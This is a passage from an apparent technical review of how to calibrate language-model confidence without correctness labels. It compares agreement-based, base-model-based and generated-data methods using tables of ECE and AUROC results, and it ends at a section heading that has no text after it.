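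The model's verdict sometimes exposes a repeated mistake. On TruthfulQA, which is built around misconceptions, Llama 3.2-3B tended to state higher confidence for wrong answers than for right ones (AUROC 0.301). Its verdict had an AUROC of 0.818 on the same questions, perhaps because the verdict compares the answer with the other options. After SECL's training, stated confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.454, so most of the verdict's advantage did not carry over.

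The revised paper by Zollo and colleagues shows how the gap varies between tasks. Using the agreement of 100 samples as the confidence, they report these root-mean-square ECEs, averaged over five Qwen3 models:

| Data set | ECE of agreement | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.037 | 0.795 |
| PolyMath | 0.064 | 0.903 |
| TriviaQA | 0.123 | 0.894 |
| SciQ | 0.168 | 0.817 |
| WebQuestions | 0.204 | 0.718 |

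Averaged over all five data sets, the ECE is 0.119, compared with 0.103 for the same models in the first version. Agreement is a good substitute for correctness in mathematics, probably because wrong calculations tend to give different answers, while a wrong fact learned in training is more likely to come out the same each time. Larger models did not have a lower ECE. It was 0.081 for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and between 0.120 and 0.140 for the other four.

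Grading may explain part of the gap on the short questions. Zollo and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains a reference answer or the reference contains it. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, a similar rule rejected more than a quarter of the correct answers. If a model keeps giving a correct answer that is missing from the reference list, it is marked wrong just as if it were repeating a myth.

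### Finding the gap with a few labels

A large gap between confidence and accuracy takes few labels to detect if the labels are for answers with the confidence being checked. In the example, the calibrated confidence is 0.9, so someone can grade 20 of those answers chosen at random. The chance that 15 or fewer are correct is 4% if the true accuracy is 0.9 and 95% if it is 0.6. Smaller gaps take more labels. Telling an accuracy of 0.8 from one of 0.9 takes about 70 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

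The check should start with the highest-confidence answers, because those are the ones users accept. Comparing overall averages can miss overconfidence at high agreement, because underconfidence at low agreement can cancel it out. Misconceptions may also cluster in one subject, so a check on mathematics can't rule them out in medicine.

The labels used to detect a gap can also be used to correct it. With fifty graded answers from the example, one could estimate the accuracy there with a typical error of 0.07, far less than the gap of 0.3. To correct the whole range, one can fit Platt scaling to the output of BASC, as with any other confidence score, which usually takes 50 to 200 labels.

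### Keeping a calibrated model calibrated

A researcher may also have labels at the start but none after the model changes. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, studied this case in models trained repeatedly on their own answers. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. They tested each round's model on the same 600 multiple-choice questions.

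Accuracy hardly changed (0.573 at the start, 0.567 at the end), and neither did AUROC (0.711 and 0.704). But confidence changed, and ended 0.049 above accuracy when measured with a temperature fitted at the start.

Training on one's own samples doesn't have to cause this. If a model with parameters $\theta$ trains on exact samples $y$ from its own distribution $p_\theta$, the average update is zero:

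$$E_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Unlike this ideal, the usual procedure trains the model on each answer twice and leaves out unlikely tokens when sampling. When Sumit and colleagues removed both differences, the uncertainty in the model's generated answers stayed flat for five rounds, though they ran this test only once.

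Their label-free recalibration corrects the drift after it happens. They first fit a temperature on labeled questions before any self-training. After each round, they choose the temperature at which the average entropy of the model's predictions (how widely it spreads probability over the options) equals that of the calibrated starting model. This step needs questions but no answers. The table shows the ECE after five rounds. Focal loss is a training objective that gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts with confidence. Reference answers are the correct answers from the data set.

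| Training | Original temperature | Matched entropy, no new labels | New temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, 1.7B | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Own answers with focal loss, 1.7B | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| Half own answers, half reference answers, 1.7B | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Reference answers only, 8B | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Matching the entropy worked nearly as well as fitting a new temperature on labels. For the smaller model, the two methods' ECEs were within 0.010 of each other for every training variant except label smoothing, where matching the entropy gave 0.102 and fitting on labels gave 0.081.

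The method depends on the original labels because the starting model was far from calibrated. Its average confidence was 0.963 but its accuracy was only 0.573, so matching its raw entropy would have preserved its overconfidence. The method also assumes that the right amount of uncertainty stays the same during training. This held here because the 1.7B model's accuracy stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 in every variant. If training had raised accuracy to 0.8, matching the old entropy would probably have made the model underconfident.

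Self-training also damaged the ranking of answers by confidence, which a single temperature probably can't repair. Accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers fell from 0.867 to 0.800 over the five rounds. Selecting training answers by confidence may add to the drift. Trained only on the more confident half of its answers, the model ended 0.046 overconfident, compared with 0.003 underconfident when trained on a random half. This was a single run, but it is a reason for caution about Self-Calibration, which also trains the model to reproduce its most confident responses.

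## Can the model's pre-trained version replace correctness labels?

On multiple-choice questions, a temperature fitted to the pre-trained version's probabilities often calibrates the finished model about as well as one fitted to an answer key. The evidence is mixed for short free-text answers. For models that write out long chains of reasoning, the pre-trained version's probabilities have predicted correctness poorly.

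### Why base models are better calibrated

A base model is a language model that has only been pre-trained to predict the next token of existing text. Post-training, by instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, then turns it into an assistant. Pre-training minimizes log loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match real frequencies. Post-training mostly rewards good answers, and the reward can be just as high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option. This difference is a plausible but unproven explanation for why post-training can worsen calibration, and Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the cause an open question in *BaseCal*.

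The loss of calibration after post-training is well documented. Luo and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions. The base model had an ECE of 0.095, while three versions with different post-training had ECEs of 0.162, 0.170 and 0.233. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in three model families on TriviaQA's free-text questions. In the Olmo2 family, whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage, raw ECE rose from 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.196 after preference training and 0.212 after reinforcement learning.

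The calibration gap between a model's base and post-trained versions is not always large. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.135 for the base version of Ministral-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, against 0.169 for the post-trained version.

### Why matching every question gives too high a temperature

Luo and colleagues' method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), fits a temperature to the post-trained model using the base model's probabilities in place of the answer key. For option $i$, let $p_i$ be the base model's probability and $q_i(T)$ the post-trained model's probability at temperature $T$. The obvious approach minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, averaged over unlabeled questions:

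$$\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i(T)}$$

Fitting a post-trained model's confidence to its base model's makes it underconfident if post-training improved its accuracy, because the base model's probabilities describe its own answers. If the base model is perfectly calibrated and the fit makes the two models' average confidences equal, the post-trained model's average confidence equals the base model's accuracy. In Kong and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Redux, a re-annotated subset of MMLU, LLaMA-3.1-8B was right on 65.4% of the questions before post-training and 70.9% after it, so its average confidence would be 5.6 points too low. The whole difference comes from questions on which the two models choose different options, since they are right or wrong together on the others.

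Those questions also push the temperature up. Luo and colleagues state as a proposition that if the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options, the best temperature for that question is infinite. Suppose there are four options, and the post-trained model's logit for A is 3.3 above the other three, which are equal. Its probability for A is 0.90 at $T = 1$ and 0.50 at $T = 3$, and it approaches 0.25 as $T$ grows. If the base model gives A 0.10, no temperature can match it, because the leading option's probability never falls below 0.25. Apart from a constant, the divergence is 3.07 at $T = 1$ and 1.68 at $T = 3$, and it approaches 1.39 as $T$ grows, so the fit keeps raising $T$.

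The proposition is exact only when the remaining options have equal logits. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, the best temperature is infinite when the average logit weighted by the base model's probabilities is no higher than the plain average. For example, the logits might be 4, 3, 0 and 0 and the base model's probabilities 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.05. The base model gives the chosen option less than 0.25 and favors the post-trained model's close second choice. But the weighted average is 2.9 and the plain average is 1.75, so the best temperature is finite, at about 2.5.

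DACA leaves out every question on which the base and post-trained models disagree. Suppose the logits are as in the 3.3 example on 100 questions. The models agree on 70 of them, and there the base model assigns probability 0.70 to the shared answer. On the other 30, it assigns 0.10 to the post-trained model's choice. Fitting the temperature on all 100 questions gives the average confidence, 0.52 ($T = 2.8$), while fitting it on the 70 gives 0.70 ($T = 1.7$).

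Both values may be wrong. If the post-trained model is correct on 70% of the questions where the two models agree and on half of the others, its accuracy is 64%, so the full fit's value is 12 points too low and DACA's is 6 points too high. DACA assumes that a temperature learned on questions where the models agree also suits the questions where they disagree.

### How DACA compares with labels

For the MMLU rows below, Luo and colleagues fitted one temperature per subject and averaged ECE over the 57 subjects. For MedMCQA and MathQA (mathematical word problems), they fitted one temperature on 30% of the questions.

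| Data set and model | Raw ECE | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| MMLU, Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| MedMCQA, Qwen2.5-72B | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3-70B | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| MathQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.328 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| MathQA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.152 | 0.075 | 0.030 |

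Luo and colleagues emphasize the Gemma result, which was 23.68% before calibration, 8.60% with DACA and 9.75% with labels. The labeled baseline used MMLU's validation split, which they call limited without giving a count. That split holds a little over 1,500 questions, or about 27 per subject, and some subjects have only about ten. Fitting a baseline on too few labels can reverse a ranking, as happened with the 20-label temperatures in an earlier comparison.

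The test sets are small too. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, or about 250 per subject. With ten bins of about 25 questions each and an accuracy of 0.75, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. Most of the remaining error in both methods could therefore be noise, and a difference of 0.011 between them is weak evidence that either is better.

DACA still matched the labeled baseline on MedMCQA, which is a fairer test because the baseline had far more questions. The results on MathQA are mixed. For Qwen2.5-14B, DACA has the lower ECE but the worse Brier score (0.220 against 0.213).

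Luo and colleagues also tried DACA on TruthfulQA, using each model's own verdict on its answer as the score. For Qwen2.5-32B, ECE fell from 0.310 to 0.052. But the Brier score after calibration was 0.252 and the log loss 0.698, slightly worse than the 0.250 and 0.693 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored, so the calibrated scores carried almost no information about which answers were right. For the 14B and 72B models, ECE was still 0.254 and 0.175 after calibration.

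### Bringing disagreement questions back with weights

The pre-trained and post-trained versions of a model disagree too often to ignore. Across the models Luo, Lin and colleagues examined, the median disagreement rate was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA. When they added the disagreement questions back to the fitting data at full weight, expected calibration error (ECE) fell until about half of them were included, then rose.

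Their method, SupportCal, keeps agreement questions at weight 1 and gives each of the others a weight between 0 and 1:

1. Divide the base model's probability for the post-trained model's choice by its probability for its own favorite. If these are 0.36 and 0.40, the ratio is 0.9.
2. Compute the same ratio for a few other base models of similar size and average the results. Ratios of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.7.
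3. Multiply the two numbers, which gives a weight of 0.63. If the base model had given the two options 0.05 and 0.85, the weight could not exceed 0.06.

The other base models are those that, on average, give the most support to the post-trained model's choices on the disagreement questions. The fit then minimizes the weighted divergence from the post-trained model's own base version.

SupportCal reduced average ECE on MedMCQA from DACA's 0.067 to 0.051, and ECE fell for all 12 models. On MathQA it reduced the average across seven models from 0.078 to 0.057. Much of the gain comes from a few models. Yi-1.5-9B, whose ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.113, accounts for more than half of the MathQA improvement, and ECE changed by less than 0.001 for two of the Qwen2.5 models. On a three-label sentiment task, SupportCal's average ECE was still 0.151, compared with 0.166 for DACA.

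The comparison has no baseline that uses labels, but it includes CAPE, which averages a model's predictions over reorderings of the answer options and needs no base model. On MathQA, CAPE's average ECE was 0.075, slightly better than DACA's, and on three of the seven models CAPE was far better than both DACA and SupportCal. For Qwen2.5-32B, ECE was 0.021 with CAPE, 0.075 with DACA and 0.074 with SupportCal.

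### Scoring free-text answers with the base model

DACA compares probabilities over a fixed list of options, which free-text answers don't have. Tan and colleagues' BaseCal gives the post-trained model's answer to the base model and uses the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. This replaces the post-trained model's confidence score instead of fitting a map to it.

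Re-scoring requires running a second model on every answer. A version that takes less compute learns a linear map from the post-trained model's final internal activations to the base model's on the same text. Fitting this map requires questions but no correctness labels. The base model's output layer then converts the mapped activations into token probabilities.

| ECE for Llama3.1-8B | TriviaQA | NQ | SQuAD | MMLU |
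|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.526 | 0.107 |
| Re-scoring with the base model | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.296 | 0.038 |
| Linear map to the base model | 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.313 | 0.034 |
| DACA | – | – | – | 0.047 |
| Temperature scaling with labels | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.031 |

Re-scoring also beat DACA on MMLU for Qwen2.5-7B (0.039 against 0.070) and Olmo2-7B (0.047 against 0.056). On TriviaQA, it did almost as well as calibrating with labels for Llama and Olmo2. On NQ and SQuAD, it removed only about half of the error, and ECE stayed above 0.2 for all three models. Good calibration on one set of factual questions therefore does not necessarily carry over to another.

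Tan and colleagues found that the linear map did as well on a data set it had not seen as on the one it was fitted on, with an average change in ECE of 0.0005, while a temperature fitted with correctness labels got worse by 0.089. This is an advantage, though the linear map's error on NQ and SQuAD was already high, so it had less room to get worse.

### Correcting contradictions between two models

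Kong and colleagues ask when a reference model can be used to prove, without labels, that another model is miscalibrated. Suppose a model assigns 10% to half of the cases and 70% to the other half, while a calibrated reference assigns 50% to every case. The true rate must then be 50%, but the model's average is 40%, so it is miscalibrated.

The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction. Under the Brier score, the forecasts become 20% and 80%. This lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whatever the true rates in the two halves are, as long as they average 50%.

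The general theorem holds for any strictly proper loss that meets mild technical conditions. A strictly proper loss, such as the Brier score or log loss, has its lowest expected value only at the true probabilities. The expected loss falls by at least the size of the correction, and improvement is guaranteed only if the two models contradict each other. If the reference is not perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed reduction shrinks in proportion to the square root of the reference's calibration error, and may vanish.

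For language models, Kong and colleagues round the confidences to a grid and count how often each pair of outputs from the base and post-trained models occurs on unlabeled questions. They then solve for the smallest correction. The correction can change the answer as well as the confidence, but accuracy hardly changed. The table gives ECE on MMLU-Redux.

| | Qwen3-8B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
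|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.053 |
| Post-trained model | 0.127 | 0.253 | 0.166 |
| After Kong and colleagues' correction | 0.035 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| After DACA | 0.099 | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| After temperature scaling with labels | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The correction did poorly on LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing about half of the error while DACA removed more than four fifths, although this base model had the lowest ECE of the three. Kong and colleagues point out that the base model gave low confidence to unusually many answers. A low-confidence reference is compatible with many possible accuracies for the other model, so it probably conflicts less with an overconfident model, and the smallest correction that resolves the conflict leaves more of the error. A reference therefore has to be informative as well as calibrated. Instead of making the smallest correction, DACA copies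 the base model's confidence on shared answers, which worked better here but has no guarantee.

The Brier scores narrow some of these gaps. For Qwen3-8B, DACA's was 0.1225 and the correction's 0.1236, despite the large difference in ECE.

### Why the base model failed on reasoning models

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), who introduced BASC in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested base-model confidence on the five Qwen3 reasoning models. They used the base model's probabilities for the answer without the reasoning and, separately, for the whole response. The table compares the results with the agreement figures from the previous section, again as root-mean-square ECE.

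| Data set | Base model, answer only | Base model, whole response | Agreement of 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.807 | 0.401 | 0.037 |
| PolyMath | 0.675 | 0.362 | 0.064 |
| SciQ | 0.608 | 0.245 | 0.168 |
| TriviaQA | 0.479 | 0.245 | 0.123 |
| WebQuestions | 0.346 | 0.136 | 0.204 |

Zollo and colleagues conclude that the base model did worse than agreement on every data set. On WebQuestions, however, its probabilities for whole responses had a lower ECE than agreement and nearly the same Brier score (0.240 against 0.232).

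In mathematics, the base model was underconfident, whereas the usual error is overconfidence. The models answered 91% of the GSM8K problems correctly, so an ECE of 0.807 means that the base model gave their answers a probability of only about 0.1. That is unsurprising if it saw no reasoning, because it would have to solve each problem in a single step. With the reasoning included, the average probability was about 0.5. A calibrator could raise these probabilities but could not fix their ranking. The AUROC of whole-response probabilities, averaged over the data sets, was between 0.34 and 0.43 for every model, so wrong responses tended to get higher probabilities than right ones.

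Zollo and colleagues suggest that long reasoning is too different from the text a base model learned to predict. Results on other tasks fit this explanation. The prompts in DACA's multiple-choice tests asked only for the option, and BaseCal's good results on TriviaQA came from models that don't reason at length. Tan and colleagues list complex reasoning among the tasks they did not test.

Model family alone can't explain the failure. Qwen3-8B is one of the five models, and on multiple-choice questions its base version had an ECE of 0.031 in Kong and colleagues' tests and helped both DACA and SupportCal. Family may still matter somewhat, since Qwen2.5-7B had the highest ECE of the three models after BaseCal's re-scoring on TriviaQA (0.112, compared with 0.031 and 0.027 for the other two).

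Zollo and colleagues took the base model's probabilities as the final confidence, as BaseCal's re-scoring does, whereas DACA uses them only to choose one temperature for the post-trained model's own scores. A poor ranking in the base model therefore need not carry over to DACA. None of these studies fitted DACA to a model that reasons at length.

An experiment could separate these explanations by running Qwen3-8B on the same multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning, and recording the base model's option probabilities in both conditions, before and after it reads the reasoning. If those probabilities were calibrated for direct answers but not after the reasoning, the reasoning would be the cause. If they stayed calibrated in both conditions, the likely cause would be averaging probabilities over a thousand or more tokens. Fitting DACA in each condition would show whether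 the base model can still be used to set a temperature when its probabilities fail as confidence scores. Repeating the experiment with a second model family would test the remaining explanation.

### What access the approach requires

All of these methods need probabilities from a base model, but they differ in when they need them.

| Method | When the base model runs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
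| DACA | While fitting | Option probabilities from the post-trained model |
| SupportCal | While fitting | The same, plus other base models of similar size |
| BaseCal, re-scoring | On every answer | Nothing further |
| BaseCal, linear map | While fitting | The post-trained model's activations and the base model's output layer |
| Correction by Kong and colleagues | While fitting | Answers and confidences from both models on the same questions |

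When a developer doesn't release the base version, another company's base model may work instead. Luo and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o on MedMCQA with three small open base models. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.080 with Llama-3-8B, 0.078 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.070 with Gemma-3-12B. The base models' ECEs were 0.095, 0.070 and 0.044, respectively, so better-calibrated base models gave better results. This method still requires access to the option probabilities of the model being calibrated.

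Unlabeled questions can't show whether a substitute reference, or even the model's own base version, is well calibrated on a new task. Kong and colleagues suggest grading a small set of answers to check the reference before relying on it. These labels are used only to choose the reference, not to fit the calibrator.

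## Can generated questions serve as a calibration set?

Generated questions can supply a rough calibration set, but they usually make a calibrator too confident. Models tend to do better on generated questions than on real ones, and an answer key written by a language model can contain the same mistakes as the answers it is used to grade. About 25 graded answers to real questions are enough to show that a calibrator is far too confident.

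### Where the labels come from

Researchers use the word "synthetic" for data sets whose labels have very different origins.

| What a language model or program generates | Where the label comes from | How the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the answer key | Comparing an answer with the generated key | The key is wrong, perhaps in the same way as the answer |
| A question about a document, or one that a program can compute | The document or the program's output | The generator misreads the document, the question has several right answers, or its wording doesn't fit the computation |
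| A new wording of a labeled question | The original answer | The new wording changes what the question asks, or a newly added wrong option is also right |

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had language models read documents one section at a time, list topics that would test an expert, and write a question, an answer and an explanation for each topic. When another language model checked the answers against the source text, all but the smaller question-writing models averaged above 9.5 out of 10.

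Rewording a question keeps its human label but can change its difficulty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a temperature fitted on 1,000 SimpleQA questions in four-option multiple-choice form. Random guessing would get 25% of those right, whereas Qwen3-8B answered only 3.1% of the open-ended SimpleQA questions correctly in tests by Yang and colleagues. A temperature fitted on the multiple-choice version therefore can't be relied on to calibrate confidence in free-text answers.

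Some data sets called synthetic contain no new questions. Huang and colleagues generated only the confidence targets, and Li and colleagues generated only the proportions in which they mixed labeled subjects.

### Writing examples at a chosen probability

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024), in *Fill In The Gaps*, used generated texts to correct the miscalibrated parts of a classifier's confidence range. Their classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model much smaller than today's, trained on six two-class tasks.

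1. Train the classifier, and compare its probabilities with the observed frequencies in each bin of a labeled validation set.
2. Select every bin where the two differ by more than 0.03.
3. Show Llama 2 7B a text from a selected bin and ask for three similar texts at a corrected probability. If the classifier is 75% sure that a camera review is negative, and this is 20 points too high, the prompt asks for texts that are 55% negative. One of the results praised a router but complained about its price.
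4. Have Llama 2 relabel the new texts, to make sure they belong to the same class as the original.
5. Retrain the classifier, either adding the new texts to the real ones or replacing the real texts from the selected bins.

The table shows the results with 20 bins and the new texts added, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Test texts | Accuracy before and after | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, generated texts |
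|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 345 | 0.867, 0.890 | 0.058 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| Subjectivity | 2,000 | 0.955, 0.959 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Banking questions | 80 | 0.708, 0.950 | 0.234 | 0.253 | 0.224 |
| Product reviews | 750 | 0.884, 0.896 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.049 |
| Paper titles | 1,200 | 0.805, 0.820 | 0.105 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| Diagnoses | 1,060 | 0.864, 0.867 | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

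Ba and colleagues report improvements of up to 34% in accuracy and 33% in ECE. The 34% gain was on the banking task, which had only 177 training texts and 80 test texts, and ECE hardly changed there. On the other five tasks, accuracy rose by less than 3% in every version of the method. The 33% improvement in ECE was on the product reviews, where a version with 15 bins lowered ECE from 0.060 to 0.040, while temperature scaling reached 0.038. Using the generated texts thus worked about as well as temperature scaling, with a small gain in accuracy.

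The method still needs labels, because it uses a labeled validation set to locate the bad bins. Its generated texts also would not work as a calibration set. If texts written to be 55% negative really were that ambiguous, 45% of them should be labeled "positive", but the relabeling step keeps them all in the original class. A calibrator fitted to them would map a confidence of 0.55 to near certainty.

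### Stand-in questions from existing data sets

A long paragraph makes many claims and has no single correctness label. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) used labels from TriviaQA to train Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with calibrated statements of confidence. Before the main training stage, the model learned to state confidence from summaries of many sampled paragraphs, in which each claim's stated confidence reflected how often it appeared in the samples.

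1. Take a question and its reference answer, such as one whose answer is *Treasure Island*.
2. Have a language model turn the question into an open request, here for a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel.
3. Let Llama write the paragraph.
4. Give the paragraph and the original question to a "reader", a model that assigns probabilities to possible answers using only the paragraph.
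5. Reward Llama with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the reference answer.

The table compares the result with a model that received rewards only for including the correct answer. Both trained on TriviaQA alone.

| | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ (biomedical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calibrated model | 64.7% | 65.7% | 56.9% | 38.9% |
| ECE, rewarded for correct answers | 0.367 | 0.359 | 0.439 | 0.620 |
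| ECE, rewarded for calibration | 0.108 | 0.088 | 0.213 | 0.342 |

The comparison model's ECE is exactly one minus its accuracy, so its paragraphs expressed no doubt and were easy to beat. The calibrated model's results across the data sets are more informative. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, which is between 0.73 and 0.78 on all four data sets. On that assumption, its confidence barely changed between TriviaQA and BioASQ, while its accuracy fell by 26 points. Band and colleagues call their data sets a proxy for the questions people meet in practice and suggest a more representative collection.

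### A calibrator fitted entirely on generated data

Published tests of generated calibration sets are rare. None seems to have calibrated a language model on questions and answers it wrote itself, then tested the calibration on questions written by people. The closest is Khan and Misri's study of Laya, in which a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote all 1,065 items. Qwen wrote each text to fit a label chosen in advance, then labeled the text again without seeing that label. Khan and Misri dropped the items whose two labels differed.

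Khan and Misri fitted one temperature per question group, using items from seven sets on topics such as hardware failures and urgency ratings. When they split the items randomly for fitting and testing, the average ECE of the groups fell from 0.143 to 0.073. When they fitted on six sets and tested on the seventh, the average was 0.099, and ECE rose on two of the seven sets. They repeated the test on 33 versions of Laya, and recalibration helped 31 of them on random splits but only 21 with a whole set held out.

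All of these sets came from the same generator, so the held-out result is still an optimistic estimate of performance on real traffic. Khan and Misri warn that "accuracy" in their study means agreement with the model that wrote the labels.

### Why generated questions are often too easy

A language model that writes questions from memory can only cover things it has learned something about, and it will write most fluently about those that appeared often in its training data. The same things tend to be common in the training data of other language models, which are trained on much the same text.

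Filtering adds to the effect. Suppose 800 of 1,000 generated questions concern well-known facts and 200 concern obscure ones. A second pass reproduces the first answer on 95% of the well-known facts and half of the obscure ones, so dropping the questions where the two answers disagree leaves 760 well-known facts and 100 obscure ones. If the model being calibrated gets 90% of the well-known facts and 50% of the obscure ones right, its accuracy on the question set rises from 82% to 85% from filtering alone.

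Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, compared generated and human-written versions of two reading-comprehension benchmarks, CondaQA (negation) and DROP (quantities). GPT-4 Turbo wrote the generated versions under the original guidelines, and they were easier for models than the human-written ones. Yet in a user study, language researchers mostly preferred the generated edits for following the guidelines, which Gill and colleagues attributed to the edits' simplicity. Someone who reads through a generated set may therefore judge it better than the human-written one without noticing that it is too easy.

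Generating questions from documents helps more with getting the answer key right than with matching the difficulty of human questions. In tests by Majurski and Matuszek, models scored slightly higher on questions generated from documents than on human questions about the same documents. Their accuracies on the two sets correlated at 0.74, which is enough for a rough comparison of models. But calibration also requires accuracy to be similar on both sets. If every model scored ten points higher on the generated questions, the correlation would be perfect and every calibrator fitted to them would still be overconfident on human questions.

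Asking for harder questions does not reliably produce them. According to *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o was instructed to write hard programming problems, then rated 384 of the 385 it wrote as medium. Those ratings are doubtful, though, since it rated most real hard problems as easy. Newer generators may do better. In a blind comparison reported in *CHIMERA* (2026), two other language models ranked problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro higher on average than problems from Humanity's Last Exam. But the judges ranked overall quality, and a given model may still correctly answer a problem that is clear and deep.

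For cases where the model is confident on all the available data, *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) makes a modified version of the model uncertain instead of looking for harder questions. It can do this by unlearning (training the model to forget), for example. It then transfers what a confidence probe learns from that version to the original model. This artificial uncertainty may not closely resemble the uncertainty that hard questions cause.

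### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

If a model writes the answer key for its own questions from memory, the key is little more than a second sample of its answers. Labels based on that key therefore measure self-consistency, as in BASC, and miss any mistake the model repeats.

The bias formula for graders gives the size of the error. Suppose 90% of the answers at some score are correct, and the key agrees with all of those and half of the wrong ones. The measured accuracy is then $0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.95$.

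An answer key written by another model shares fewer mistakes with the model being calibrated, but it still shares some. Khan and Misri had Gemma 4 31B relabel their items, and it agreed with the stored label on 94 to 99% of them, depending on the set. Leaving out the 37 disputed items changed the average ECE very little (from 0.143 to 0.138 before recalibration and from 0.073 to 0.070 after it), so errors made by only one of the two models had little effect on it. This check can't detect errors that both models make.

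Taking the answer from a document reduces shared mistakes, but only if the question is valid. Gill and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo passages, had it write eight questions for each, and used further calls to filter them. One of the researchers then checked samples by hand and found 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. An earlier check of 16 DROP questions had found all of them valid, which would happen about 15% of the time if 88.7% of the full set were valid.

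### A worked example, and the check that exposes the error

Suppose we fit a calibrator on generated questions, where 95% of the answers with a raw confidence of 0.9 match the answer key. On users' questions, only 75% of the answers with that confidence are correct. The best temperature for the generated questions is 0.75, which makes the model more confident, but the best temperature for users' questions is 2. The table gives the loss on users' questions for answers with a raw confidence of 0.9.

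| | Confidence given | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrator from generated questions | 0.95 | 0.228 | 0.787 |
| No calibrator | 0.90 | 0.210 | 0.655 |
| Calibrator from real questions | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.562 |

The calibrator has made calibration worse, and a user who expects five errors in 100 accepted answers gets 25. On fresh generated questions, however, the same calibrator would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about zero at this score.

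Moderate amounts of both biases can produce a gap this large. If the answer key agrees with half of the wrong answers, a true accuracy of 0.90 is measured as 0.95. The odds of a correct answer at that score then have to fall from 9 to 1 on generated questions to 3 to 1 on real ones. A drop in overall accuracy from 85% to about 65% is enough, by the Bayes' rule argument used earlier for transfers between benchmarks.

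To find the gap, someone has to grade answers to real questions:

1. Draw questions at random from what users actually ask, and have the model answer them with the prompt and settings it will have in use.
2. Keep answers to which the calibrator gives about 0.95, and pick 25 of them at random.
3. Have a person grade them against a reliable source, without seeing any generated key.
4. Reject the calibrator if four or more are wrong.

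If the true accuracy is 0.95, this test raises a false alarm 3% of the time. If it is 0.75, the test detects the error 90% of the time. With 16 answers, and three or more wrong counted as a failure, the false-alarm rate is 4% and the detection rate is 80%. Distinguishing 0.95 from 0.85 takes about 50 answers, and distinguishing it from 0.90 takes more than 150. Passing is weak evidence of good calibration, since 24 correct answers out of 25 are compatible with any accuracy from about 0.80 upwards.

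The check uses about as many labels as fitting a temperature directly on real questions, which takes 10 to 50. Generated questions are therefore most useful for estimating what can't be estimated from a few dozen labels, such as the shape of the curve across the whole range of scores. A researcher could keep that shape and use the real labels to estimate a single shift of the logit. In the example, the shift is −1.85, which lowers 0.95 to 0.75.

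## Can calibration data from other tasks replace labels on a new one?

Labels from other tasks can replace labels on a new one if the tasks are similar. On exam subjects left out of training, a temperature predicted from the questions alone worked nearly as well as one fitted on the subject's own labels. The prediction becomes unreliable when the new task is of a different kind, such as arithmetic when the earlier tasks were trivia. Much of the gain comes from simply reusing one temperature fitted on all the other tasks together.

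### Predicting a calibrator from the questions

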